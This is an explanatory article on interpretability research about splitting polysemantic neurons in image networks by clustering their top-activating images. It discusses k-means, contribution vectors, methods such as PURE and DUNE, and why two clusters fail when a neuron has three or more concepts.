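# Choosing the number of clusters when splitting neurons that respond to several concepts

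## What is counted when a neuron is said to respond to several concepts?

An image-recognition network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons, and researchers studying how such a network works often begin by asking what each neuron responds to. Some neurons respond to a single thing, such as curved lines or dog heads, but many others respond strongly to several things with no apparent connection. One way to separate these is to collect the images that activate the neuron most, group them by the activity they produce inside the network, and treat each group as its own concept. This sorting is called clustering, and a common method for it requires choosing the number of groups, K, in advance. Nobody knows K for a neuron that hasn't been examined yet, and what K would count is also less clear than it seems.

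### Neurons and their reference sets

A neuron multiplies each activation from the layer below by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It usually passes the sum through a function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, a single number. In a convolutional network, a neuron (many papers say "channel") applies the same weights at each position in the image, so it produces one number per position. The largest of these can serve as the neuron's activation for the whole image.

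A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds strongly to two or more unrelated concepts, and *monosemantic* if it responds to one. A much-discussed polysemantic example is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes this unit as responding to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs. Feature visualization, a technique that optimizes an artificial image until it activates the neuron strongly, produces pictures of a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. The pictures show no sign of a common element, which is evidence against the neuron responding to some hidden property that all three share. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections in a network harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the link amounts to 25 connections that, as Olah and colleagues point out,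 nobody can consider individually.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a 1981 paper by Geoffrey Hinton that had already raised the possibility of a neuron responding to several concepts, and notes that neuroscientists call the same thing in brains "mixed selectivity".

To study a neuron, researchers usually run many images through the network and collect the n images that activate the neuron most strongly, called its *reference set*. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) used the 100 strongest images from the ImageNet test set for each of the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of the image classifier ResNet-50. For neuron 696, these images contain dog faces as well as printed text and other horizontal lines. A reference set can also hold items smaller than whole images. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) collects single image positions,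 or single tokens in a transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches and processes each patch as a token), so one photograph can enter the set several times for different regions.

K counts concepts only among the neuron's top n activations in the reference set, so it may miss a concept that activates the neuron only moderately. Bağcı and colleagues note that a larger n includes weaker activations and may bring in more concepts. K also depends on the choice of data. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Over ten billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were the letters "he" inside German words beginning with "Schönhe", so counting concepts in those 20 alone would give a K of one or two.

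### Why networks mix concepts

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. (A "feature" is roughly what "concept" means here, a property of the input that the network represents.) A layer of d neurons is a d-dimensional space, which has room for only d directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. The layer can therefore represent many features if it tolerates some interference between them. Olah and colleagues found that one layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron for cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top, while the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still recover which of the two was present as long as cars and dogs do not appear together, so the network doesn't need a separate car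 neuron in that layer.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports a similar trade-off in small artificial networks. As features became sparser, meaning present in fewer inputs, neurons went from representing one feature to a few, and then gradually more. The same model could contain neurons that represented one feature and neurons that represented several. This progression gives no reason to treat two concepts per neuron as a natural limit.

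Polysemanticity and superposition are different claims, though people often confuse them. According to Gurnee and colleagues, polysemanticity is local, so one can demonstrate it on a single neuron, while superposition is global, and showing it conclusively requires identifying more features than there are neurons. Superposition implies polysemantic neurons by the pigeonhole principle. If a layer represents far more features than it has neurons, its neurons must on average respond to more than one feature each.

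A neuron can respond to several concepts even when its layer has no superposition, so finding such a neuron does not settle whether the layer is in superposition. Suppose concept A pushes the activations of two neurons in the direction (1, 1) and concept B pushes them in the direction (1, −1). The two directions are at right angles and there are as many neurons as concepts, so nothing is in superposition, yet the first neuron responds equally to A and B. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines superposition in terms of the directions of features rather than individual neurons.

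### Vectors, distances and k-means

A clustering algorithm receives each image as a vector, a list of numbers that places the image as a point in a space with one axis per number. The researcher chooses which numbers to use. They can be the activations of all the neurons in a layer (an activation vector), or the amounts that each neuron in the layer below contributed to the studied neuron's activation (a contribution vector). They can also come from a separate model such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions (an external embedding). Two images count as similar if their points are close together, usually in straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each axis.

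The most familiar algorithm is k-means. It divides n points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into K clusters $C_1, \dots, C_K$ so as to make the following sum small:

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in C_k} \lVert x_i - \mu_k \rVert^2, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{1}{|C_k|} \sum_{i \in C_k} x_i .$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centroid of cluster k, the mean of its points, and J is the sum of the squared distances from each point to the centroid of its cluster. The algorithm starts with K provisional centroids, then alternates between assigning each point to the nearest centroid and moving each centroid to the mean of the points assigned to it. Neither step can increase J, so the algorithm converges, though not always to the lowest possible value of J.

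The result of k-means can depend on where the centroids start, as an example with six points on a line at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21 shows. With K = 3 and starting centroids at 0, 10 and 20, the algorithm immediately finds the three obvious pairs, moves the centroids to 0.5, 10.5 and 20.5, and stops with J = 1.5. If the centroids start at 0, 1 and 10 instead, it assigns the last four points to the third centroid, moves that centroid to 15.5, and stops with J = 101. The usual remedy is to run k-means from many starting positions and keep the result with the lowest J.

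Restarting k-means more times does not determine K, however. For K from one to six, the lowest possible values of J for these six points are 401.5, 101.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. Adding a cluster keeps lowering J until every point has its own cluster, so a researcher who also minimized J over K would end up with six clusters of one point each. The researcher therefore has to choose K some other way, and k-means will divide the points into that many clusters even if they form no groups.

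The objective also defines what a cluster is. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) observes that centroid methods heavily penalize large distances within a cluster and ignore whether gaps separate the clusters. Real patterns, such as objects in images, can spread widely and still belong together. Hierarchical and density-based algorithms build clusters on different principles and do not need K in the same way.

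### One concept or three?

Suppose clustering splits a neuron's reference set cleanly into knives, forks and spoons. The neuron could be counted as responding to three concepts or to one, cutlery. Gurnee and colleagues call such a neuron *faceted*, because it activates for different things with a shared meaning. They call a neuron that activates for dice and for poetry *polysemantic*. Clustering finds several groups in both cases, so it cannot by itself distinguish faceted neurons from polysemantic ones. Gurnee and colleagues concede that their definition of "shared meaning" is currently subjective, and they leave making it precise to future work.

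The vocabulary that Gurnee and colleagues use goes back to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, 2016). Its standard example is a neuron for the class "grocery store", which has to fire for both rows of produce and a storefront, though they look nothing alike. Olah and colleagues' glossary treats polysemantic neurons as a special case of multifaceted ones, whereas Gurnee and colleagues contrast the two. Even for 4e:55, the count varies within Olah and colleagues' essay. The body lists three things that the neuron responds to, but the glossary calls it "the cat/car neuron", which names only two.

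Some of this is quibbling over words, but not all of it, because K could be a count of quite different things.

The count could be the number of groups that *look* different. An external embedding comes closest to this count, since pictures that look alike tend to get similar vectors. Nguyen produced separate synthetic pictures for eight types of image that activate the grocery store neuron. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) showcases channel 1680, whose strongest image patches separate into two visibly different clusters of roughly 54 and 44 percent. By this count, the cutlery neuron probably has three concepts.

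K could also be the number of groups that deserve different names. A person reading an explanation wants names, but their number depends on the vocabulary used and how finely it divides concepts. The same 2025 study acknowledges that "semantic distinctness" is relative to the categories of the language model that does the evaluating. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) examined neurons in a version of CLIP together with the attention heads they feed, which are components that combine information from different parts of the image. Neuron 624 as a whole responds most to butterflies, but its contribution through one particular head responds most to butterfly clothing. The study found several such sub-concepts in every neuron it sampled at random, so dividing concepts more finely will usually increase the count. The network's own categories may also not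 match any ordinary name. One neuron that Gurnee and colleagues would label "French" fires on French text, but also on a French name in a passage that is not in French.

The remaining candidate is the number of groups that *different parts of the network* compute. The evidence for this count is the circuit behind each response, meaning the earlier neurons and connections that produced it. Bağcı and colleagues work from the assumption that if two distinct concepts activate the same neuron, the network should have used different upstream circuits for them. For a neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans, they expect the contribution vectors to form three clusters. This count is attractive for understanding the network because it doesn't depend on a viewer's judgment or a vocabulary.

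It is still an assumption that different concepts imply different circuits, and even if they do, two different circuits can serve the same concept. In InceptionV1, for example, Olah and colleagues traced two mirrored pathways through three layers, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, and then both feed into neurons that respond to a dog head in either orientation. Counting pathways would give such a neuron two concepts, but hardly anyone would call it polysemantic, and Olah and colleagues consider it a genuine detector of one thing.

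Neuron 271 of ResNet-50 is an opposite case. As far as Dreyer and colleagues can tell, it responds to triangular shapes, which appear in toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the dogs and windmills in separate groups, and a person asked to name the concepts would probably do the same, but they seem to be a single concept in the network. Dreyer and colleagues therefore ask whether images should be separated by how they look or by how the model represents them, and they leave the question open.

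Statisticians also face this problem outside neural networks. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that no data set has a unique true clustering, because whether two objects belong together depends on the purpose of the clustering. He distinguishes *realist* aims, to discover some real structure, from *constructive* ones, to find a useful division. Even with a realist aim, he warns, researchers cannot tell from the data alone which structure is the real one. In biology, families, genera, species and subspecies can all appear as clusters in the same measurements, so the biologist has to choose the level.

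The choice between these senses depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to switch off a neuron's response to dogs while keeping its response to text needs groups that the network computes separately. Someone writing labels for a human reader needs groups with different names, and can accept two circuits under one label. Problems arise when a study forms its groups in one sense and evaluates them in another. Dreyer and colleagues cluster by contributions from the layer below but measure success by distances between CLIP embeddings, so a neuron like 271 can count against their method even when the clusters correctly reflect the network's computation. They acknowledge this disadvantage of evaluating with CLIP.

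## How does clustering split a neuron?

All methods that split a neuron by clustering sort its reference set into K clusters, then turn each cluster into something that can represent one concept. They differ in which vectors they use, what they turn each cluster into, and how they set K.

### Clusters as starting points for pictures

The approach began as a way to improve feature visualization, which usually starts from random noise. Different starting noise tends to produce the same picture, so a neuron that responds to several things gets one picture, often with pieces of those things jumbled together. The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* describes early work by Wei and colleagues, who recorded a classifier's activations over its entire training set, clustered them, and optimized an image for each centroid.

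Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune developed a more systematic version in 2016, using a variant of the ImageNet classifier AlexNet. For the neuron that represents the class "bell pepper", they recorded 4,096 activations from the layer just before the output for each of the roughly 1,300 training images of bell peppers. They reduced each vector to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, and then to two numbers with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map. They divided this map into ten clusters with k-means. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest to the centroid and started the optimization from that blurry average instead of from noise. The results included a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant.

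A neuron in the middle of the network doesn't correspond to a class, so its images can't be chosen by class. Nguyen instead used the 1,000 images (or image patches), out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most, and represented each by the activations of the neuron's layer. Later methods also used k-means to cluster the activation vectors of a reference set.

Nguyen chose ten clusters manually and calls finding the true number of facets an important open question. One neuron in the study responds to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, and its synthetic picture looks like a blend of a turtle and a diver. More clusters might have separated the animals from the divers, or the neuron may detect "something underwater" in general, with nothing to separate. Nguyen tried two other techniques for tracing which parts of an image had activated the neuron, but neither showed which explanation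 was right. The clusters are also uncertain because k-means measures distances on a t-SNE map, which tries to keep neighbors together but does not preserve the sizes of the gaps between groups.

A poor choice of K does little harm when the clusters are used to make pictures. An unnecessary cluster just produces a redundant picture, and the optimized picture sometimes doesn't reflect its starting point anyway. For one neuron, the optimization turned both a white photocopier and a truck into something like a yellow dog. The choice matters more once researchers treat each cluster as a part of the neuron.

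### Clusters as directions

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) used clusters to replace a neuron with several directions in its layer's activation space. They studied a layer of 2,048 neurons near the end of the image classifier Inception V3, using 130 random ImageNet images per class. For each image, they averaged each neuron's activation over all positions to get an activation vector of 2,048 numbers. The chosen neuron's reference set was the 100 images that activated it most.

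They first ran a hierarchical clustering algorithm, which merges nearby images into larger and larger groups, and stopped it at a chosen distance to get the number of clusters. They then passed that number to k-means as K. The reason for running a second algorithm was that k-means provides centroids, which make it easy to remove images that sit far from the rest of their cluster. They also dropped any cluster with fewer than five images. Finally, they averaged the activation vectors $a_i$ left in each cluster $C_k$ and scaled the average to length one:

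$$m_k = \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i \in C_k} a_i, \qquad v_k = \frac{m_k}{\lVert m_k \rVert}.$$

O'Mahony and colleagues call $v_k$ a *concept vector*. Its direction combines many of the layer's neurons, and a researcher can score any image by how far its activation vector extends in that direction.

Neuron 35, for example, responds to apples and to sports scenes, and three of its top images contain a net-like pattern. The hierarchical step found three clusters, but the five-image rule removed the net cluster because it was too small, leaving two concept vectors. The final count therefore depended on that rule as well as on K. The nets could have been a minor concept or a coincidence, and the rule cannot distinguish the two. Only 52 of the 100 images remained after cleaning, so the two vectors represent the neuron's most typical images rather than the whole reference set.

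The directions look cleaner than the neuron. The images furthest along one direction show apples, and those furthest along the other show sports. Feature visualization produces nothing recognizable for neuron 35, but it produces round shapes with a hollow for the stem for the apple direction, and large green squares like playing fields for the sports direction.

O'Mahony and colleagues also tested the concepts on eight people, three of them experts in the field, using the first eight neurons in the layer to avoid picking favorable examples. In four questions, participants had to spot an intruder among four images from another concept vector, and all of them got every question right. They also agreed with the suggested labels for four sets of images in 31 of 32 answers (97 percent). The test was small, and while the intruder questions could have revealed two clusters that looked alike or a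 cluster with no theme, they could not have revealed a concept that the cleaning step had removed.

### Clustering by what drove the neuron

An activation vector describes everything that a layer detects in an image, whether or not it has anything to do with the neuron under study. Dreyer and colleagues replaced it with a contribution vector in their method, PURE. Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron i in the layer below, and y the activation of the studied neuron. The contribution of neuron i is

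$$c_i = a_i \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i},$$

its activation multiplied by the gradient, which measures how much y would change if $a_i$ changed slightly. In the simplest case, the studied neuron is active and computes a weighted sum of the layer below. The gradient is then just the weight $w_i$, so $c_i = w_i a_i$, and the contributions add up to the neuron's activation minus its constant. A neuron in the layer below gets a contribution of zero if it was silent or if the studied neuron ignores it. The formula is a simple form of layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes a neuron's activation backward through the network and divides it among the neurons below in proportion to what each supplied.

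Dreyer and colleagues compute a contribution vector for each of the neuron's top 100 ImageNet images and run k-means on the vectors. They treat each cluster as a separate *virtual neuron*, represented by its centroid, without changing the network. To decide which virtual neuron is active for a new image, they compute the image's contribution vector and find the nearest centroid.

Suppose a neuron has one centroid for dogs at (5, 0) and one for text at (0, 5), where the first number is the contribution from a fur detector and the second is the contribution from a detector of letter strokes. A new image with contributions (4, 1) is 1.4 away from the dog centroid and 5.7 away from the text centroid, so it counts as a dog response. An image of a dog beside a sign, with contributions that might be (3, 2.9), also counts as a dog response, but only barely, and the assignment doesn't show that the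 text contributed too. An image of something else is still assigned to one of the two clusters, because the rule has no option for "neither". K therefore sets the number of possible labels for every later image, as well as for the 100 in the reference set.

Computing the contributions takes a partial backward pass through the network, so PURE needs slightly more compute than clustering activations. But Dreyer and colleagues' published code computes the vectors in advance, so a researcher can try several values of K without running the network again.

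PURE is based on the assumption that each concept has its own circuit, but it uses only the last step of that circuit. If the layer below already mixes dogs and text in the same neurons, the two concepts could produce similar contribution vectors even though their circuits differ further down. Clustering on whole circuits might separate them, but Dreyer and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Why the vectors come before K

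The choice of vectors determines which groups exist for K to count. Take a neuron that gives a weight of 1 to a fur detector and to a letter-stroke detector, and a weight of 0 to detectors for sea and grass. Four invented images all activate it equally:

| Image | Activations below (fur, strokes, sea, grass) | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Dog by the sea | (5, 0, 8, 0) | (5, 0, 0, 0) |
| Dog on grass | (5, 0, 0, 8) | (5, 0, 0, 0) |
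| Sign by the sea | (0, 5, 8, 0) | (0, 5, 0, 0) |
| Sign on grass | (0, 5, 0, 8) | (0, 5, 0, 0) |

Splitting the activations into K = 2 clusters gives a sum of squared distances of J = 128 if the clusters separate dogs from signs, and J = 50 if they separate sea from grass. K-means would therefore group the images by background and put a dog and a sign in each cluster, even though K is correct. Separating dogs from signs using the contributions instead gives J = 0.

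The apparent number of concepts changes too. The activations form four distinct points, one for each combination of subject and background, so someone looking for the natural number of groups would probably choose four, but the contributions form only two. The same problem can occur with a monosemantic neuron. If a neuron responded only to fur, the activation vectors for dogs by the sea and dogs on grass would still form two groups, and a good method for choosing K could correctly report two groups that have nothing to do with the neuron.

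Dreyer and colleagues found that neuron 1028 in one of their networks responds to vegetation on the horizon. The vegetation takes up a small part of each picture, and some pictures also contain airplanes or boats. These objects affect the activation vectors, so images that activate the neuron for the same reason end up farther apart. The contribution vectors are more specific to the vegetation.

Contribution vectors still depend on how strongly a concept appears. A faint dog with contributions (2, 0) is closer to a faint sign at (0, 2) than to a vivid dog at (10, 0), so k-means may group images by strength. Bağcı and colleagues remove this effect by scaling every contribution vector to length one before clustering, which leaves only the neurons' relative contributions. Both dogs then become (1, 0), and the sign becomes (0, 1). The scaling probably matters more for a large reference set, since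 its activations can vary more. PURE uses the top 100 images, while Bağcı and colleagues use the top 400,000 tokens in their illustrated examples.

### How the vectors compare on real networks

Dreyer and colleagues compared three kinds of vectors for splitting neurons in ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, image classifiers of increasing depth. They split each neuron in the second-to-last layer (512 neurons in ResNet-34) by clustering its top 100 images. They represented these images with activation vectors, as O'Mahony and colleagues had done, with contribution vectors, or with embeddings from DINOv2, a separate image model trained without labels.

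They scored the clusters with CLIP. They cropped each image to the part that had activated the neuron and computed a CLIP embedding of the crop. They then calculated the average distance between embeddings in the same cluster and the average distance between embeddings in different clusters. For good clusters, the first should be small and the second large. Cropping makes the score fairer because CLIP would otherwise respond to the same irrelevant backgrounds that affect activation vectors.

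Contribution vectors separated the crops better than activation vectors did on all three networks. In the main comparison, on ResNet-101 with K = 2, they came close to DINOv2, which Dreyer and colleagues treat as an ideal visual separation. This is fairly impressive because DINOv2 worked from the same crops as CLIP, whereas the contribution vectors came from the full images. The advantage over activation vectors also held for K from three to five.

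A second experiment used no clusters, so its results did not depend on K. Dreyer and colleagues took the top 50 images of each neuron and measured the distance between every pair (1,225 pairs per neuron) using CLIP, activation vectors and contribution vectors. On all three networks, distances between contribution vectors again matched CLIP distances better than distances between activation vectors did, as measured by correlation. This makes it unlikely that the advantage in the first experiment was an artifact of k-means.

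Neither experiment isolates the reason for the advantage, though. The activation vectors came from the neuron's own layer and the contribution vectors from the layer below, so the two differ both in layer and in whether the neuron's weights are applied. Clustering the unweighted activations of the layer below would show how much the weighting adds. Dreyer and colleagues also split every neuron in the layer, although they think most are rather monosemantic. The average score therefore includes many neurons that did not need splitting, and it may be a poor measure of how well the method splits those that did.

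Bağcı and colleagues provide some further evidence from a different kind of network, a transformer version of DINOv2. They compared their method, DUNE, which clusters contribution vectors, with two versions that cluster raw activations. The activation versions scored better on how similar a unit's top images are in the network's own activation space, which is unsurprising because their clusters came from that space. DUNE did better when three vision-language models judged which sets of images were more coherent, and much better on a test of how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation on new images. The versions also differ in how they build units from the clusters, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using contribution vectors either.

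### Where the clusters and CLIP disagree

Dreyer and colleagues examined several neurons in ResNet-50 for which clustering activation vectors works poorly. It tends to fail when a large share of the reference set belongs to one ImageNet class. The top images of neuron 143, for example, include many custard apples. These images resemble one another in so many ways that they form one cluster, and all the other images go into the second, however varied they are. The same happened with sliding paper screens for neuron 385, lacewings for neuron 614 and buckeyes for neuron 1055. Most of neuron 1147's images, by contrast, come from different classes, so none of the activation vectors are much alike and the clusters are noisy.

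Contribution vectors do not always solve this. For neurons 614 and 1055, the lacewings and buckeyes are also very close together in contribution space, and the clusters again do not match CLIP's. A concentration of one class can therefore distort both methods. With K = 2, one tight group of similar photographs can fill a whole cluster, so everything else goes into the other.

For other neurons, CLIP may be the problem. Neuron 1032 seems to respond to lines that spread out from a center, but CLIP groups its images by the objects in them and puts the dogs together. The clearest case is neuron 271, which seems to detect triangular shapes in both dog ears and toy windmills. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, and DINOv2 can't reliably correct this because it also represents what an image looks like rather than what this neuron responds to.

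If neuron 271 detects only triangular shapes, there is also no right way to divide it into two, yet the CLIP score would still favor a split into dogs and windmills. The triangle interpretation is tentative because Dreyer and colleagues inferred it from looking at the images and did not test the neuron with triangles that belonged to neither dogs nor windmills.

These cases point to a weakness in using CLIP for the comparison. Agreement with CLIP is reasonable evidence when the concepts also look different, as dog faces and printed text do. It is much weaker evidence for abstract shapes and patterns, where contribution vectors are meant to find similarities that are not obvious from the objects in the picture. Dreyer and colleagues suggest using human feedback or controlled settings instead, but people may also sort such images by the objects in them.

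### From virtual neurons to real ones

*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) applies the same idea to text. It multiplies the vector that enters a language model's neuron by the neuron's input weights, element by element, and clusters the results. These products, $w_i a_i$, are the simple form of the contribution vector. Two passages that the model represents very differently can end up close together if their representations are similar in the components that the neuron uses.

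Other work has tried to turn the clusters into real parts of the network. Bağcı and colleagues call the splits made by PURE and by O'Mahony and colleagues virtual, and argue that techniques such as feature visualization cannot be applied to them directly. That claim seems too strong for concept vectors, since O'Mahony and colleagues applied feature visualization to theirs. The objection is fair for PURE, whose virtual neurons sort the original neuron's responses into groups but have no incoming weights of their own.

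*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) replaces a polysemantic neuron with several neurons that each respond to one concept. According to Bağcı and colleagues, this method needs labeled images and leaves behind an extra neuron that is hard to interpret. DUNE needs no labels and replaces the neuron with *subunits*, which each carry part of the original neuron's weights.

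To divide the weights, DUNE averages the contribution vectors in each cluster and scales the result to length one. For each neuron in the layer below, it then compares the sizes of that neuron's entries in these averages. Suppose there are three clusters and the entries for a fur detector are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05. The first entry is much larger than the others, so the first cluster's subunit receives the whole weight from the fur detector. If the entries were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.05, the first two subunits could receive half each. If they were 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, the entries would be too similar to favor any cluster, and each subunit would receive a third. A margin, which DUNE selects separately for each neuron, determines how large the difference has to be. DUNE also divides the neuron's constant among the subunits, so their activations always add up to what the original neuron computed before its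 ReLU or similar function.

Bağcı and colleagues tested whether the clusters mattered or whether having more units was enough. They divided each neuron's weights into random groups, and the resulting subunits did substantially worse on all three of their measures of how well a unit corresponds to one concept. The network's output can't show which split is better, because any division of the weights adds up to the original neuron. The sum would be just as exact if DUNE divided a neuron with three concepts into two subunits, or a neuron with one concept into eight.

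## Why do two clusters fail when a neuron has three or more concepts?

PURE's illustrated examples all use K = 2, which is enough for some neurons. For example, Dreyer and colleagues show a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to printed letters and to orcas, and k-means puts each concept in its own cluster. But their paper also shows two neurons, 1177 and 141, that each appear to respond to three concepts, and two clusters do not separate those concepts cleanly.

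To find polysemantic neurons, Dreyer and colleagues measured the average distance between the CLIP embeddings of each neuron's 100 cropped images, for all 2,048 neurons in the layer. They then divided each neuron's embeddings into two clusters and measured how much closer together images in the same cluster were than images in different clusters. This difference was larger for a few hundred neurons than for the rest, which suggests that they are more polysemantic. The images for neuron 1177 were far apart overall, but those within each cluster were not much closer together. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to the neuron having three concepts.

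Neuron 141, which seemed to have three concepts, came from a random sample of five neurons. Of the other four, two looked monosemantic and two split well into two concepts. One neuron in five is very weak evidence of how common such neurons are, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about half a percent to 72 percent. Both diagnoses also rest on looking at the images and at two-dimensional maps of their vectors. Dreyer and colleagues tried larger values of K, but they report averages over whole layers, which do not show whether three clusters would separate the concepts in these two neurons.

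The papers also don't explain why two clusters fail, so the calculations below don't come from them. They use idealized neurons with neatly separated concepts, which should be the easiest case for k-means.

### Three equal concepts

Suppose a neuron responds to m concepts with q images each, and the centers of any two concepts are the same distance d apart. The k-means objective J then has two parts, the variation within each concept and the differences between concepts that share a cluster. Only the second part depends on how the concepts are grouped.

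The sum of squared distances from a set of points to their mean equals the sum of squared distances over all pairs, divided by the number of points. A cluster that contains a whole concepts therefore adds

$$\frac{1}{aq}\cdot\frac{a(a-1)}{2}\,q^2 d^2 = \frac{q(a-1)}{2}\,d^2$$

to J. With a single cluster for everything, a = m and the between-concept part is $q(m-1)d^2/2$. With two clusters, one containing a concepts and the other m − a, it is

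$$\frac{q(a-1)}{2}d^2 + \frac{q(m-a-1)}{2}d^2 = \frac{q(m-2)}{2}\,d^2 .$$

The split removes $qd^2/2$, which is a fraction 1/(m − 1) of the original amount. This is all of it for two concepts, half for three, and a quarter for five. In general, K clusters remove (K − 1)/(m − 1) of it, if K ≤ m.

J also doesn't depend on a, so it is the same however the whole concepts are grouped. A neuron that responds equally to dogs, printed text and wheels has three possible groupings, because any one of the three can stand alone while the other two share a cluster. Four concepts allow seven groupings and five allow fifteen. Nothing in k-means favors one grouping over another.

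Restarting k-means doesn't help either. It can stop at any of these groupings, because in each one every concept's center is closer to its own cluster's centroid than to the other one, and keeping the run with the lowest J can't break an exact tie. Real images never produce an exact tie, but accidental differences can decide the grouping, such as a few extra photographs of one concept or a background that two concepts happen to share. Someone who repeats the analysis with different images could find text grouped with dogs instead of wheels.

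If two of the concepts are more similar, k-means will tend to merge them, and the result can be a sensible coarse division. For example, a neuron that responds to dogs, wolves and cars would probably split into animals and cars. Using two clusters works worst when the concepts are unrelated, which is the case that "polysemantic" describes.

### Rare concepts

Concepts rarely take up equal shares of a reference set. Merging a group of a images with a group of b images, whose centers are a distance d apart, adds

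$$\frac{ab}{a+b}\,d^2$$

to J. Now suppose that the reference set contains 60 images of dogs, 25 of printed text and 15 of wheels, still with equal distances between them. K-means has to merge two of the groups, and the three options have different costs:

| Concepts that share a cluster | Increase in J |
|---|---|
| Dogs and text | 17.6 d² |
| Dogs and wheels | 12.0 d² |
| Text and wheels | 9.4 d² |

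The best solution with K = 2 therefore puts dogs in one cluster and everything else in the other. This time one grouping is better than the others, but because of the number of images, not because text and wheels are similar. K-means would merge dogs with wheels instead only if text and wheels were at least 13 percent farther apart than dogs and wheels.

The result can also look successful. The split removes about two thirds of the between-concept variance, compared with half for three equal concepts, and the larger cluster contains only dogs. A researcher who looks mostly at the larger cluster might conclude that the split has separated the neuron's concepts, and might dismiss the smaller cluster as noise because it would look like a leftover set of odd images.

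This may be part of what happens when one ImageNet class dominates the reference set, as custard apples do for neuron 143. With K = 2, we cannot tell whether the other cluster contains one more concept, several, or none.

### What happens to a mixed cluster

When text and wheels share a cluster, PURE represents both with a single centroid. If we add a detector of round rims to the earlier example with fur and letter strokes, the contribution vectors are (5, 0, 0) for dogs, (0, 5, 0) for text and (0, 0, 5) for wheels. The centroid of 25 text images and 15 wheel images is about (0, 3.1, 1.9). This corresponds to an image that activates the neuron partly through strokes and partly through rims, but the reference set contains no such image.

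A new, clear picture of a wheel is 4.4 away from the mixed centroid and 7.1 away from the dog centroid, so PURE assigns it to the mixed cluster. That is the better choice of the two, but the picture then activates the same virtual neuron as text does. Suppressing this virtual neuron to stop the network reacting to watermarks would also suppress its reaction to wheels.

PURE's rule can also assign images of the correctly separated concept to the mixed centroid. Averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector, so the mixed centroid lies closer to zero, as do the vectors of images that activate the neuron only weakly. A faint dog with contributions (1, 0, 0) is 4.0 away from the dog centroid but 3.8 away from the mixed one, so the rule would label it as text or wheels. With three centroids, it would count as a dog. In this example, the error affects every dog image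 with contributions below about a quarter of the usual strength, and such images are likely to be common outside the top 100. Scaling all contribution vectors to length one, as Bağcı and colleagues do, prevents this error but does not separate text from wheels.

Mixing concepts also causes a different problem for labels. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) present a tool that describes a neuron by averaging the CLIP-type embeddings of its top images. The tool picks the candidate label whose embedding is closest to this average, or no label if the similarity is too low. Dreyer and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can match expected concepts less well, and the same should apply to a mixed cluster.

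A mixed cluster may still match one of its concepts well enough to get a misleading label. If the embeddings of text and wheels have a cosine similarity of 0.5, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles, then the average embedding of 25 text images and 15 wheel images has a similarity of 0.93 to text and 0.79 to wheels. The tool would probably label the cluster "text", and a reader couldn't tell from the label that it also contains wheels.

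Removing images that lie far from the rest of their cluster, as O'Mahony and colleagues do, can make this worse. In the mixed cluster, the wheels are 0.63 d from the centroid and the text images only 0.38 d, because the centroid is closer to the larger group. A cleaning step would therefore tend to remove wheels first. The remaining cluster would look pure and its label would be correct, but the third concept would be missing from the analysis.

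### Scores that fall as concepts are added

Researchers also use two-cluster splits to measure how polysemantic a neuron is. A reasonable measure should not decrease when a neuron gains another unrelated concept, but two published measures can.

The first measure, which Dreyer and colleagues used to search for polysemantic neurons, is the average distance between images in different clusters minus the average distance between images in the same cluster. Let s be the distance between two images of the same concept and d the distance between two images of different concepts. With two concepts and two clusters, the score is d − s.

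Now take m equally common concepts and put a of them in one cluster and the remaining m − a in the other. Two images from different clusters always belong to different concepts, so their distance is d. Two images from the same cluster may or may not share a concept. Out of all the pairs within clusters, the proportion that do is $m/(a^2+(m-a)^2)$, ignoring a small correction for the fact that an image does not pair with itself. The average distance within clusters is therefore a mixture of s and d, and the score becomes

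$$(d-s)\cdot\frac{m}{a^2+(m-a)^2}.$$

When the concepts are grouped as evenly as possible, the score is 1, 0.6 and 0.5 times (d − s) for two, three and four concepts. Adding a third concept leaves the distance between clusters unchanged but raises the distance within the mixed cluster, which lowers the score. Less even groupings score lower still, with a factor of 0.4 when four concepts are grouped as one and three. K-means treats this grouping and the even one as equally good, so chance can decide which score the neuron gets.

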